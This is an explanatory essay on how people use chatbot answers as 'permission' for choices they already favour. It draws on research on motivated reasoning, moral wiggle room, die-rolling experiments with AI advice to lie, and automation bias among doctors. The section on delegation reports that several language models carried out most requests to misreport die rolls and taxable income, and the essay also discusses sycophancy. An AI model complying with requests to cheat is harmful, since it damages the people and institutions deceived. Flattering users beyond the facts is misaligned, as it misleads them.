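# AI answers as permission for what users already want to do

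## What it means for an answer to serve as permission

People ask AI chatbots for help with decisions as well as facts, and many already lean toward one option. An answer that tells them nothing new can still matter, because it gives them something to cite as justification. Psychologists and economists have studied this use of reasons and advice for decades, mostly with human advisers or no adviser at all, and much of what they found also applies to chatbots.

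In a hypothetical case, a woman wants to swim across a cold lake alone. She knows that cold water sometimes gets good swimmers into trouble, and she has stayed on the shore for two weekends, partly because she can imagine what her sister would say if it went wrong. She tells a chatbot that she swims this distance in the pool every week, so crossing the lake alone should be fine, shouldn't it? The chatbot replies that the plan is reasonable for an experienced swimmer and suggests wearing a bright cap. She swims across on Saturday, though she still thinks the lake is just as dangerous as she did before she asked.

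### A phrase from politics

Political consultants would call what she was looking for a "permission structure". An early printed use of the term is in *The Message Keeper*, Jason Zengerle's November 2008 New Republic profile of David Axelrod, then Barack Obama's chief strategist. In 1989 Axelrod had worked for Michael White, a black candidate for mayor of Cleveland who needed white votes. Axelrod's protégé Ken Snyder recalled him believing that some white voters almost needed a permission structure before they would consider a black candidate. The city's daily newspaper, the Plain Dealer, provided one by endorsing White. Axelrod's own term for this was "third-party authentication". White won 81 percent of the vote in the white wards, and The New Republic credits the endorsement and White's life story with most of that. But his opponent in the general election was also black, and a newspaper's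 endorsement is also evidence of a candidate's quality, so it is unclear how much of that vote came from permission.

Obama made the phrase "permission structure" widely known at a news conference on April 30, 2013. In the transcript, *The President's News Conference* (The American Presidency Project, 2013), he describes Republicans in Congress who understood "deep down" that they ought to compromise but feared losing their seats in primary elections. He said his side would try to "create a permission structure for them". The next day, reporters asked whose permission these lawmakers wanted. According to National Review, the press secretary, Jay Carney, seemed surprised and replied that people at the White House commonly used the phrase.

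Aides gave a fuller account to Talking Points Memo's *Obama’s ‘Permission Structure’ And His Last, Best Chance*. The plan was for senators of both parties to work out a budget deal while Obama kept out of sight. Republican senator Pat Toomey had just admitted, after a gun bill failed, that some in his party did not want to be seen helping the president. Obama's absence would have made it easier for senators to cast a vote that some of them already favored, without teaching them anything about the budget.

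Sellers worked on a similar problem long before AI. Ernest Dichter, a psychologist from Vienna, arrived in New York in 1938 and became one of the best-known market researchers in America. Horowitz, in *The Birth of a Salesman*, credits him with "a decidedly anti-puritanical vision", in which buying things was a form of personal growth and no cause for guilt. Food labels can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Belei and colleagues reported in 2012 that a "low fat" claim on an indulgent food could ease the buyer's inner conflict and increase how much people ate. The label can also be informative, since the food may really contain less fat.

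Popular use of the term contains the same mixture. ModelThinkers' *Permission Structure*, a page on a website of thinking tools, defines it as an "emotional and psychological justification" that lets people change their beliefs or behavior with their pride intact. The page acknowledges that formal definitions are rare and that the idea could not be traced to any one person. Its examples include both social proof and plain new information. A campaign has no reason to care which of these wins the vote. The difference matters when judging an AI system's answers, because a false belief calls for a correction, but correcting the facts does not remove an excuse. The useful sense of the term is therefore narrower. A permission structure is a reason or outside authority that lets a person do what they already wanted to do and feel justified.

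### Why wanting to is not enough

The best-known explanation of why people need a reason to do what they want comes from work on motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by a wish for a particular conclusion. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) argues that people try to build a case for that conclusion that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and give the conclusion up if they cannot. In an earlier experiment by Kunda, people read an article describing caffeine as risky for women. Women who drank a lot of it were less convinced than women who drank little, but only when the article presented the risk as serious. Men showed no such gap.

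Kunda also recounts a study by Thomas Gilovich of sports fans whose team had lost. They lost faith in the team, but regained it when someone pointed out a fluke that might have decided the game. The fans had wanted to keep believing but lacked a reason to, though Kunda grants that fans of winning and losing teams may have started with different beliefs. A chatbot can supply many such reasons, and many users may also see it as the dispassionate observer they would otherwise have to imagine.

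In *Reason-Based Choice* (1993), Shafir, Simonson and Tversky explain choices by the reasons people find for them. In one experiment they discuss, students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those told that they had passed, 54 percent would buy, as would 57 percent of those told that they had failed. But only 32 percent of those who did not yet know the result would buy, and most of that group preferred to pay $5 to keep the offer open until they found out. Students who knew their result could see the holiday as a celebration or a consolation, while those still waiting had neither reason to buy, although they would probably go whether they passed or failed. Ziano and colleagues repeated the test in 2021 and found the same pattern for the holiday, but not for a gambling problem from the same original research.

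In experiments on "elastic justification" in the 1990s, Christopher Hsee found that a tempting but irrelevant feature swayed people more when the feature that should have decided the matter was uncertain. Uncertainty leaves room to interpret the relevant feature in whichever way favors the tempting option. An answer such as "it depends on your experience" leaves the swimmer room to judge their own experience in favor of what they already want to do.

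There is more evidence for what economists call moral wiggle room, meaning features of a situation that let people act selfishly without looking selfish, even to themselves. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, had one person choose a payout for themselves and a stranger. In the plain version, the chooser could take $6 and leave the stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. In another version, the chooser saw only their own payout but could click a button to see the stranger's for free. Choosers were significantly less generous in this version. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment double-blind, with controls for other explanations, and confirmed the result. *Ignorance by choice*, a meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. About 40 percent of participants avoided information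 they could easily have had, and altruistic behavior fell by 15.6 percentage points.

These choosers really were unsure whether they were harming the stranger, so they were not merely feeling better about a known harm. Their not clicking the button suggests they were using that uncertainty as an excuse, because someone who cared about the stranger and only wanted the facts would have clicked it. A few may have skipped it out of haste.

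Self-licensing is the weakest of these foundations. The theory holds that a good deed, or even a reminder of one's own goodness, frees a person to behave worse afterward. In a 2009 study by Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin, people who had written about themselves in flattering words offered less to charity than people who had used unflattering ones. In 2014, Blanken and colleagues tried three times to replicate findings from that study with larger samples and failed each time. Kuper and Bott concluded in 2019 that publication bias had inflated the average effect in the literature. It would be unwise to base claims about chatbots on this theory. The license it describes also comes from the person's own record and doesn't require anyone else's approval.

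### A simple model of license and information

A small model helps to keep the different influences of an answer apart. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities. Suppose that a person acts when

B > pH + G

where B is the benefit they expect, p is the chance of harm as they believe it to be, H is the size of that harm, and G is the cost to them of acting without a justification. G may consist of guilt, of what other people would think, or of the prospect of having no defense if things go wrong.

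Suppose that for the swimmer B = 10, p = 0.06 and H = 100. Her expected harm, pH, is 6, which is less than B, so she would swim if she considered only the risks. But with G = 6, pH + G is 12, and she stays on the shore. If the chatbot's yes then reduces G to 2 without changing p, the sum falls to 8 and she swims.

This is the license effect, the part of an answer's influence that comes from making an act easier to justify without changing beliefs about its risks. The information effect is the part that comes from changing what the person believes about the facts or risks. An answer that convinced her the chance of harm was 0.03 would also have led her to go into the water, with G still at 6.

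| What the answer changes | p | G | pH + G | With B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.06 | 6 | 12 | She holds back |
| Justification only | 0.06 | 2 | 8 | She swims |
| Belief about risk only | 0.03 | 6 | 9 | She swims |
| A little of both | 0.05 | 4.5 | 9.5 | She swims |
| Justification, but with worse news about risk | 0.12 | 2 | 14 | She holds back |

In the fourth row, neither change would have been enough alone. With p at 0.05 and G still at 6, the sum is 11, and with G at 4.5 and p still at 0.06, it is 10.5. So there is no good answer to which change caused the swim, and real conversations are probably more like this row than the simpler ones above it.

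In this model, permission can also change the decision only of someone for whom B is larger than pH but smaller than pH + G. Such a person thinks the benefit outweighs the expected harm but won't act without a justification. For the swimmer, this means any p between 0.04 and 0.10. Below that range she needs no permission, and above it permission isn't enough, because the expected harm exceeds the benefit even when G = 0.

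Persuasion can work on more people than a license can, because a license requires that the person was already inclined toward a choice before asking. A persuader can win over somebody who had no wish to go, either by raising B with a description of the sunrise from the middle of the lake or by arguing that p is lower.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or side with the user beyond what the facts warrant. It is a fault in an answer and can be checked by comparing the answer with the facts, whereas a license is an effect on the person who reads it. If the chatbot's reply had been, truthfully, that her pool times were ordinary, that about six in a hundred such crossings go badly, that no rule forbids them and that the choice was hers, it would have contained no praise and would have confirmed the risk she already believed in. Yet "the choice is yours" may be all she was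 waiting for, in which case G drops from 6 to 2 just as before. People could therefore still use a model's answers in this way after its developer had trained out all flattery. Flattery can also occur without a license, as when a chatbot's reply overpraises a poem and no decision depends on it.

The model does not fit well when wanting to act changes what people believe. Kunda's caffeine drinkers doubted the evidence because they did not like it, which in the model's terms means that wanting to act lowered p. If a chatbot's answer helps someone talk themselves into a lower p, the change counts as an information effect in the model, even though the wish to act caused much of it. Counting only cases where beliefs stay fixed will therefore understate how much people use answers to justify what they already wanted to do.

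### Five signs, and what else could produce them

Nobody outside a laboratory can observe G, so observers have to rely on behavior. If people use answers as permission, their behavior should show five patterns, though each can also have innocent causes. People follow welcome advice and ignore unwelcome advice. They change their actions without changing their beliefs. They word their questions to get a yes, stop asking once they get one, and afterward shift the blame to the adviser.

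People may follow welcome advice more readily than unwelcome advice because they are looking for a justification, which only a yes provides. But someone who leans toward an act usually has grounds for it, and it is reasonable to give more credit to advice that fits what one already knows. Kunda raises this objection to much of the older research. Smokers found an official report on the dangers of smoking less convincing than nonsmokers did, but they may have thought smoking less dangerous before reading it. Her caffeine study partly met the objection, because men presumably held the same prior beliefs as women and had less to lose. Some people who appear to follow a yes would have gone ahead anyway, so a convincing test also needs a comparison group that gets no advice. Automation bias, which means relying on a computer's output instead of checking for oneself, is easier to rule out because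 it should lead people to follow a no as readily as a yes.

A change in action without a change in belief comes closest to the definition of the license effect, and it is the hardest of the five to establish, because a small change in belief can go undetected. The swimmer will go in if p falls from 0.06 to 0.03, but a questionnaire with steps of ten percentage points would miss that fall. Beliefs can also differ when the stated numbers are the same. Kunda describes an experiment by Arrowood and Ross in which groups gave the same percentage chance that people in their position would have to take a test, but made different predictions about whether they would have to take it themselves. She suggests that people can read one figure, say 60 percent, as "slightly likely" or "somewhat likely" depending on what they hope for. An answer may also raise B, or explain how to do the thing, without changing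 either risk or justification. Die-rolling experiments, in which players can lie about a roll for money, avoid part of this problem because the players know the facts before they get any advice.

People may stop at a yes because searching takes effort, so they search only until they find something good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. But if they accept a yes at once and answer every no with a rephrased question, effort alone does not explain it. Some imbalance is still sensible, because a surprising no deserves a second look on the merits. A person who keeps asking after several yeses is probably seeking reassurance rather than permission, asking repeatedly for confirmation that a feared outcome will not happen. A long and careful exchange does not prove that someone has an open mind. Kunda suspected that people with more to lose from a mistake may work harder to justify the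 belief they want, though nobody had seriously tested this when she wrote.

The swimmer asked a leading question, whose wording made the answer she hoped for more likely. She mentioned the pool and left out the cold. Leaving the button unclicked in the wiggle-room game similarly keeps an inconvenient fact out of the way without effort. But people also ask leading questions out of habit or politeness, or because it is normal to check a guess by stating it and asking whether it is right. A user may also leave out the cold because they don't know it matters. Wording is stronger evidence that someone wants permission when they ask again after a no and leave out the detail that led to it.

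Blame is the last sign to appear, often after something has gone wrong. If part of G is the fear of having no defense, then an adviser who can take the blame lowers G in advance. In another version of the wiggle-room game, two people choose at once, and the selfish split takes effect only if both pick it. More people pick it than when they decide alone. Shared responsibility seems a better explanation for this than hidden information, because a selfish outcome reveals what both people chose. But a person whom an adviser misled about the risk will also blame the adviser, and with better reason. Someone in a lawsuit has a financial reason to blame the adviser, and memory after a disaster is a poor guide to what anyone thought before it. The complaint "it told me I could" is therefore weak evidence that the answer served as permission, unless a record shows what the person believed and wanted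 before asking.

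## Advice to lie in a die-rolling game

A die-rolling game in which players can lie for money is one of the clearest tests of advice as permission, because advice can't change what players believe they rolled. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) used such a game in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* to compare advice from people with advice from an AI model.

### The game and the advice

Each player rolled a die in private and reported the result. Each reported point was worth £0.50, so a 6 was worth £3. All players earned a fixed £1.20, but only one in ten, drawn at random, was also paid for their report. The experimenters could not tell whether any one player had lied, but they could detect lying across a group because honest reports of a fair die average 3.5. The stakes were small, but other researchers have found that people who lie in this game are also more likely to dodge fares on public transportation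 or miss work without a reason.

The experimenters recruited 367 other people to write the advice and randomly assigned them to promote either honesty or dishonesty. Those promoting honesty could earn £3 if a reader then reported the true roll, and those promoting dishonesty could earn £3 if a reader reported a 6. Their texts had to be at least 50 words and could not contain numbers or reveal that the writer stood to gain. The experimenters then trained GPT-J, an open-source language model, separately on the honest and the dishonest texts and used it to generate 302 new ones.

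Two coders who did not know the experiment's design checked samples of the human and AI texts for coherent writing and clear advice in the intended direction. About 79 percent of the AI texts passed, compared with 57 percent of the human texts promoting honesty and 65 percent of those promoting dishonesty. The experimenters drew 20 texts of each kind from those that passed, 80 in all. The screening kept the comparison between human and AI advice fair, but it also meant players saw only AI advice that people had approved.

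The game had 1,817 players, about 200 in each of nine groups. One group read no advice. The other eight covered every combination of human or AI author, honest or dishonest advice, and known or unknown source. Players who weren't told the source knew only that there was a 50 percent chance an AI had written the advice.

### What the advice changed

Every group lied to some extent. Honest reports would average 3.5, but players who had read no advice reported 3.98 on average, and those who had read AI advice to lie, without knowing its source, reported 4.59. The difference between these two groups is 0.61 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.89), or about 0.4 standard deviations. Overreporting more than doubled, from 0.48 to 1.09 points. Players who had read AI advice to be honest reported 4.00 on average, almost the same as those who had read no advice.

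| Advice (source unknown to players) | Average report | Share reporting a 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 21% |
| Be honest, written by a person | 3.92 | 19% |
| Be honest, generated by AI | 4.00 | 22% |
| Lie, written by a person | 4.58 | 39% |
| Lie, generated by AI | 4.59 | 32% |
| Expected if everyone were honest | 3.50 | 17% |

Telling players the source of the advice did not change the rolls they reported. Players who knew that an AI had generated the advice to lie reported an average roll of 4.61. Those who did not know the source could win £1 by guessing it after the game, and 401 out of 803 guessed correctly, no better than chance.

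Paying writers only for a 6 might have produced unusually pushy texts, so Leib and colleagues ran four extra groups. These used advice from writers whose pay rose and fell with the reader's, and AI texts based on that advice. All four groups reported higher rolls than the players without advice, although for AI advice of unknown source the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066).

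*The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) reported the same asymmetry between honest and dishonest advice in an earlier version of the game, with 1,572 participants and an older model, GPT-2. In each pair, one player rolled a die and reported the result, and the partner heard the report before rolling and reporting too. They earned money only if their reports matched, and higher matches paid more. Only the first player read advice. First players reported 4.99 on average after AI advice to lie, and 4.22 both after AI advice to be honest and after no advice. The effect of the advice to lie was about half a standard deviation. A high report could also earn money for the partner, which gave players another excuse to lie and may be why they reported more than 3.98 even without advice.

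Players who received no advice overreported their rolls in both experiments. Their average report exceeded the 3.5 expected from honest reporting by 0.48 points in the later experiment and 0.72 in the earlier one. Honest advice had room to lower these reports, so a floor effect does not explain why it failed. In the later experiment, the confidence interval for the effect of honest AI advice runs from a fall of 0.28 points to a rise of 0.31. The advice therefore did not remove all of the overreporting, but it could have removed about half without the experimenters detecting it.

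We would expect people who want permission to follow welcome advice and ignore unwelcome advice, and these players roughly did. Another possible explanation is that the instructions had already asked players to report what they rolled, so advice to be honest only repeated them, while advice to lie was new. The experimenters also didn't ask players beforehand what they were inclined to do. Higher reports paid more, so everyone had a motive to lie, but some players may not have thought of lying until the advice suggested it. The advice would have persuaded those players or given them the idea, rather than permission to do what they already wanted.

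### An excuse or a social norm

A player who reads advice to lie may also conclude that lying is common in this game, or that others approve of it, and so lie too. This would be a change in belief about a social norm rather than about risk.

After the game, Leib and colleagues asked players to rate from 0 to 100 how appropriate, common and justifiable it was to report more than they had rolled. Among players who knew the source of their advice, the average rating for appropriateness was 34 after advice to lie and 26 after advice to be honest. The averages were 76 and 67 for how common it was, and 41 and 28 for how justifiable it was. So the advice shifted beliefs about norms, but it shifted ratings of justifiability most.

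The experimenters also tested how much these ratings could explain the lying. Without controlling for the ratings, players who read AI advice to lie reported rolls 0.59 points higher than those who read AI advice to be honest. Controlling for the ratings reduced this difference by about a third, to 0.40 points. Players who considered lying more justifiable or more common reported higher rolls, while ratings of appropriateness made no clear difference. These results fit a mixture of license and social norm, as the researchers also conclude.

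However, the ratings are weak evidence about causes because players gave them after reporting their rolls. Someone who has just lied for money has a reason to call lying justifiable or to believe that everybody does it. Two thirds of the effect also remains after accounting for the ratings. Some of this remaining effect may come from players feeling licensed to lie, or seeing lying as normal, in ways the questions did not measure. Players may also have assumed that experimenters who hand out advice to lie do not mind being lied to, in which case the permission would come more from the experimenters than from the AI.

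The advice had a similar effect whether it came from a person or an AI. This is an objection to the social-norm explanation, because if the advice worked mainly as a sign of what other people do, a person's opinion might have a different effect from a program's output. The objection is weaker because the experimenters told players that the AI had learned from advice written by other participants, so its texts could also be evidence of what people think.

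Players also divided the responsibility for their report between themselves and the adviser, on a scale from 0 (all mine) to 100 (all the adviser's). They kept most of it themselves, and assigned about as much to AI advisers (28 on average) as to human ones (27). Players who assigned more to the adviser did not report higher rolls once the other ratings were taken into account, so these data do not support the idea that people lied because they could shift the blame.

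GPT-2 and GPT-J are now very old models that predate ChatGPT. The players also got a single paragraph they had not asked for, whereas a chatbot user can describe their situation and argue with the reply. People may also have become better at recognizing AI writing. *A moral Turing test* (2026) asked participants whether a person or a language model had written justifications for moral and other choices. They did better than chance, but were right less than 75 percent of the time. Better detection would probably not have made the die-rollers more honest, since those who knew the advice came from an AI lied just as much.

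### Whether other people accept the excuse

Advice can reduce the actual social consequences of an act, not just the ones a person imagines, if other people are more forgiving toward someone who followed it. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested whether people are more forgiving in such cases in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*

In this experiment, 60 people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Before choosing, some read advice from a person or from GPT-4 recommending one of these options, and others read none. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged every combination of advice and choice. Each evaluator received 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them on punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points for each point spent. The points were worth £4 per 100, and the experimenters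 carried out a random selection of the punishments, so punishing someone could cost the evaluator money.

Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing a selfish choice that someone had made without advice. They spent 4.34 if the person had read selfish advice, about a fifth less, and 6.12 if the person had ignored advice to be generous. The reduction after selfish advice saved the decision-maker about 13 pence. It was nearly the same whether the advice came from AI or a human, with evaluators spending averages of 4.33 and 4.35 points. Even when the person had read selfish advice, evaluators punished selfish choices much more than generous ones, on which they spent about 2 points.

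A general approval of people who follow advice, whatever the advice, explains only part of the leniency. Evaluators punished people who made the generous choice 0.50 points less if they had followed advice than if they had defied it. For selfish choices, the difference was 1.78 points, more than three times as large.

Leib and colleagues also asked evaluators to divide responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser, again from 0 to 100, with higher numbers assigning more to the adviser. The average was 37.8 when someone had followed selfish advice from a human, 35.7 when the advice came from an AI, and 15.9 when someone had made the selfish choice against a human adviser's recommendation. Evaluators therefore considered people slightly more responsible for their selfishness if they had followed an AI rather than a human, but did not spend more to punish them. The researchers treat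 these results as exploratory and suggest that evaluators may have been unwilling to pay for a difference of only two points. Evaluators could also punish only the decision-maker, which may have drawn their attention away from the adviser.

The leniency might not carry over fully to someone who consults a chatbot in private. Evaluators knew what the advice recommended but did not read it, and nothing suggested that the decision-maker had sought approval. An onlooker who learned that someone had reworded a question until the chatbot agreed might be less forgiving. Each evaluator also compared all the situations and answered reminder questions about the advice before each decision, so the advice probably stood out more than it would in ordinary life.

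### Telling a machine to cheat

A person who follows an AI's advice to lie still has to type in the false number, but with delegation the person only gives an instruction and the machine enters the false number. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on delegation, including what happens when people can get a dishonest outcome without explicitly asking for one.

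In one experiment, 597 people played a game with ten die rolls that paid one cent per point. Those who reported the rolls themselves were honest in 95 percent of cases. The die appeared on a computer screen, which tends to make people more honest, so this figure is not comparable with those from the private game. Others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program. When they had to write out which number to report for each roll, about 75 percent asked for honest reports. When they trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example data, about 50 percent did. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", the share fell to about 15 percent.

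A second experiment let people choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were nearly the same. The categories do not match perfectly, since any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating, and some people may have picked a middle setting without much thought. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported die rolls instead. Like the unclicked button in the wiggle-room game, the dial lets people avoid being explicit about what they are choosing.

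Written instructions to a language model did not have the same effect as the dial. People described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, close to the share among people who had to write out the rules. In the die game, they did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked other people to. In a second game, about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, they asked machines to declare 83 percent of the income and people to declare 85 percent.

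Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, although they were paid to follow instructions. The four language models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, carried out about 95 percent in the die game and 60 percent in the tax game. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's request reduced cheating the most. With the other warnings, three of the four models still usually cheated in the die game when told to. These models are out of date, and current ones may comply at different rates.

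In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people asked for more cheating when they could leave it to a machine to work out how, and a machine was less likely than a person to stop them. These results are closer to evidence about moral cover in general than to evidence that a chatbot's approval makes people cheat, because the machine did not approve of anything before people gave their instructions.

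### How good the reasons have to be

If advice works as an excuse, its effect should depend on whether it could persuade Kunda's dispassionate observer. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested how good the reasons have to be in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, using everyday dilemmas and texts generated by GPT-4o. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell their uncle a laptop for $200, then finds they could get $300 online. Participants rated what should be done on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option).

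Advice moved participants' answers in both directions, and as in the die game, its source made little difference. In a study with 189 people, those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. It did not matter whether the advice was labeled as coming from ChatGPT or from a philosopher with a PhD, although participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy. In another study, 490 people first asked an AI adviser their own questions. In half of the conditions, the experimenters had told the model to give useless answers. It advised one participant, for example, to deal with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance. When the same adviser then gave sensible advice about the dilemma, it was as persuasive as an adviser that had been helpful all along.

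In that study, selfish advice changed answers by an average of 22 points and altruistic advice by 15. This looks like a milder form of the asymmetry in the die game. But participants in these studies tended to favor the altruistic option before reading any advice, so altruistic advice may have had less room to change their answers. In a later study with the same kind of dilemma, for example, the groups given selfish advice with either good reasons or no reasons started at an average of 25.

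That later study, with 663 people, used only selfish advice and varied the reasons for it. Some participants read sensible arguments for taking the higher offer. Others read a recommendation to take it, with a neutral restatement of the dilemma as filler. The rest read absurd arguments, for example that a laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated if it sold for only $200. The recommendation without reasons made answers 6.9 points more selfish, and the sensible arguments were no more persuasive. *Justification optional* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2026) also found that reasons made no difference, in an experiment with 1,269 people on a dilemma about sacrificing lives.

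A recommendation without reasons gives people no new information about the laptop or the uncle, so its effect fits the idea that people use it as permission. The effect also fits deference, in which people treat the recommendation itself as evidence of what is right, and Landes and colleagues interpret it this way. The study could have distinguished these explanations better if it had included altruistic advice without reasons, because people who defer should follow that advice as readily as selfish advice, while people looking for an excuse would have no use for it.

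The absurd arguments backfired, and people who read them gave answers 6.9 points more altruistic than before. The researchers had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it. An AI's recommendation therefore seems able to sway people without a supporting argument, but a plainly ridiculous argument can undo its effect. However, participants had no money at stake in the dilemma, and someone who really stood to gain $100 might accept worse arguments.

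## Doctors shown a wrong recommendation

Players in the die game earned more money if they took the advice to lie. A doctor who reads an invented case in an experiment gains nothing from choosing one diagnosis over another, so a wish for permission is unlikely to be why that doctor follows a computer's wrong advice. Medical experiments therefore show automation bias largely by itself, which makes it easier to work out how much permission would add to the effect.

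### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the experimenters planted errors in three of the six. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

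Three physicians scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. Doctors shown sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, and those shown flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the group shown sound recommendations and 76.1 percent in the group shown flawed ones.

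These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice, so the loss in the flawed cases was probably about twice as large. But some doctors in the comparison group may have reached the right diagnosis only because ChatGPT suggested it, so the difference between the groups includes the absence of that help as well as correct judgments that bad advice overturned. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. GPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters less here because the experimenters planted the errors.

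Doctors may defer to advice from people much as they defer to advice from AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice, but the experimenters labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate under either label. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) covers a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was an AI or a person. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a consultant.

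### What makes people check

Research on automation bias, which began in aviation, distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them. A physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT makes an error of commission, while one who forgets a necessary test because ChatGPT didn't list it makes an error of omission.

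Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the older experiments and concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices, and both teams and individuals. They attributed much of it to people shifting their attention away from an automated task when other tasks compete for it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it, which fits the results from Pakistan. Training may still reduce it. *Check the box!*, a study of automated hiring, describes a flight simulation in which participants who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group.

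Workload matters for the same reason. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists heavy workloads, complex tasks, short deadlines and trust in the system among the conditions that make the bias more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested for data. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes if a correction took extra work or if they already thought well of AI.

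Accountability can give doctors a reason to check an AI's advice if they will have to answer for a wrong diagnosis, or to go along with it if they fear having to explain a disagreement. In flight simulations, making people responsible for their accuracy or overall performance reduced the bias, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) suggests that this matters for judges and other decision-makers whom the public can watch. But Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research finding that these doctors may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

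Experience gives some protection against wrong recommendations. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. A real product with so many errors might soon lose its users' trust, so these figures are a poor guide to how often such mistakes happen in hospitals.

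### A test that separates automation bias from license

Suppose a doctor at the end of a long shift wants to send home a patient with chest pain. She thinks this is probably safe but doesn't want to be the only one who thought so. If an AI system recommends discharge and she discharges the patient, her behavior doesn't show whether she deferred to the system or used it as permission for what she already wanted to do. A recommendation to admit the patient would help distinguish the two. If she is prone to automation bias, she would be expected to accept this recommendation too, but if she wanted permission, she would look for a reason to reject it.

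| | She follows the advice | She does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is welcome | Automation bias and license both predict this | Suggests distrust of the adviser |
| Advice is unwelcome | Automation bias predicts this | License predicts this, but so do distrust and good clinical judgment |

A doctor "follows" the advice only if it changes what she would otherwise have done. If she would have admitted the patient anyway because she had no excuse not to, then admitting him after the AI recommends it isn't evidence of deference. A test needs a record of what people were inclined to do before they saw any advice, and a comparison group that got none. The trial in Pakistan compared two kinds of advice and didn't record first judgments, so its results can't be used to fill in this table.

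### Studies that recorded the first judgment

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images, and to do it again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7 percent, an expert moved from the correct side of a clinical threshold to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. This is within the range of 6 to 11 percent that Goddard and colleagues found in their 2012 review of other medical fields. In another 29 cases, the AI's estimate led an expert to correct a mistake, and estimates were more accurate overall with the AI than without it.

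The 7 percent is a share of all assisted estimates, including those in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The rate must be higher among cases where the AI could have misled someone. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and experts often disagree about tumor percentages, so some of the 38 might have changed their minds after two weeks anyway.

The researchers also estimated how much weight the experts gave to the advice, using a standard formula:

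final estimate = (1 − w) × first estimate + w × advice

If an expert first estimates 20 percent, the AI's estimate is 40 and the expert settles on 30, w is 0.5. When Rosbach and colleagues fitted separate weights to all the data, they got 0.55 for the expert's own estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. A ten-second countdown raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. It also raised the average error in wrong reversals from 19 to 28 percentage points, but did not make them more frequent. On a related scale of reliance from 0 to 1, experts with more than 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five, other things being equal. Higher confidence in the first estimate was also associated with slightly lower reliance.

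The experts were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted them, whether or not it was correct, even though the results so far look like moderate automation bias. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) had already examined this reluctance in the same experiment in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, using cases in which both the expert's first estimate and the AI's were wrong. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 when it was close to the expert's and 0.43 when it was not. Experts were also more confident when the AI agreed with them (3.87 versus 3.24 on a five-point scale).

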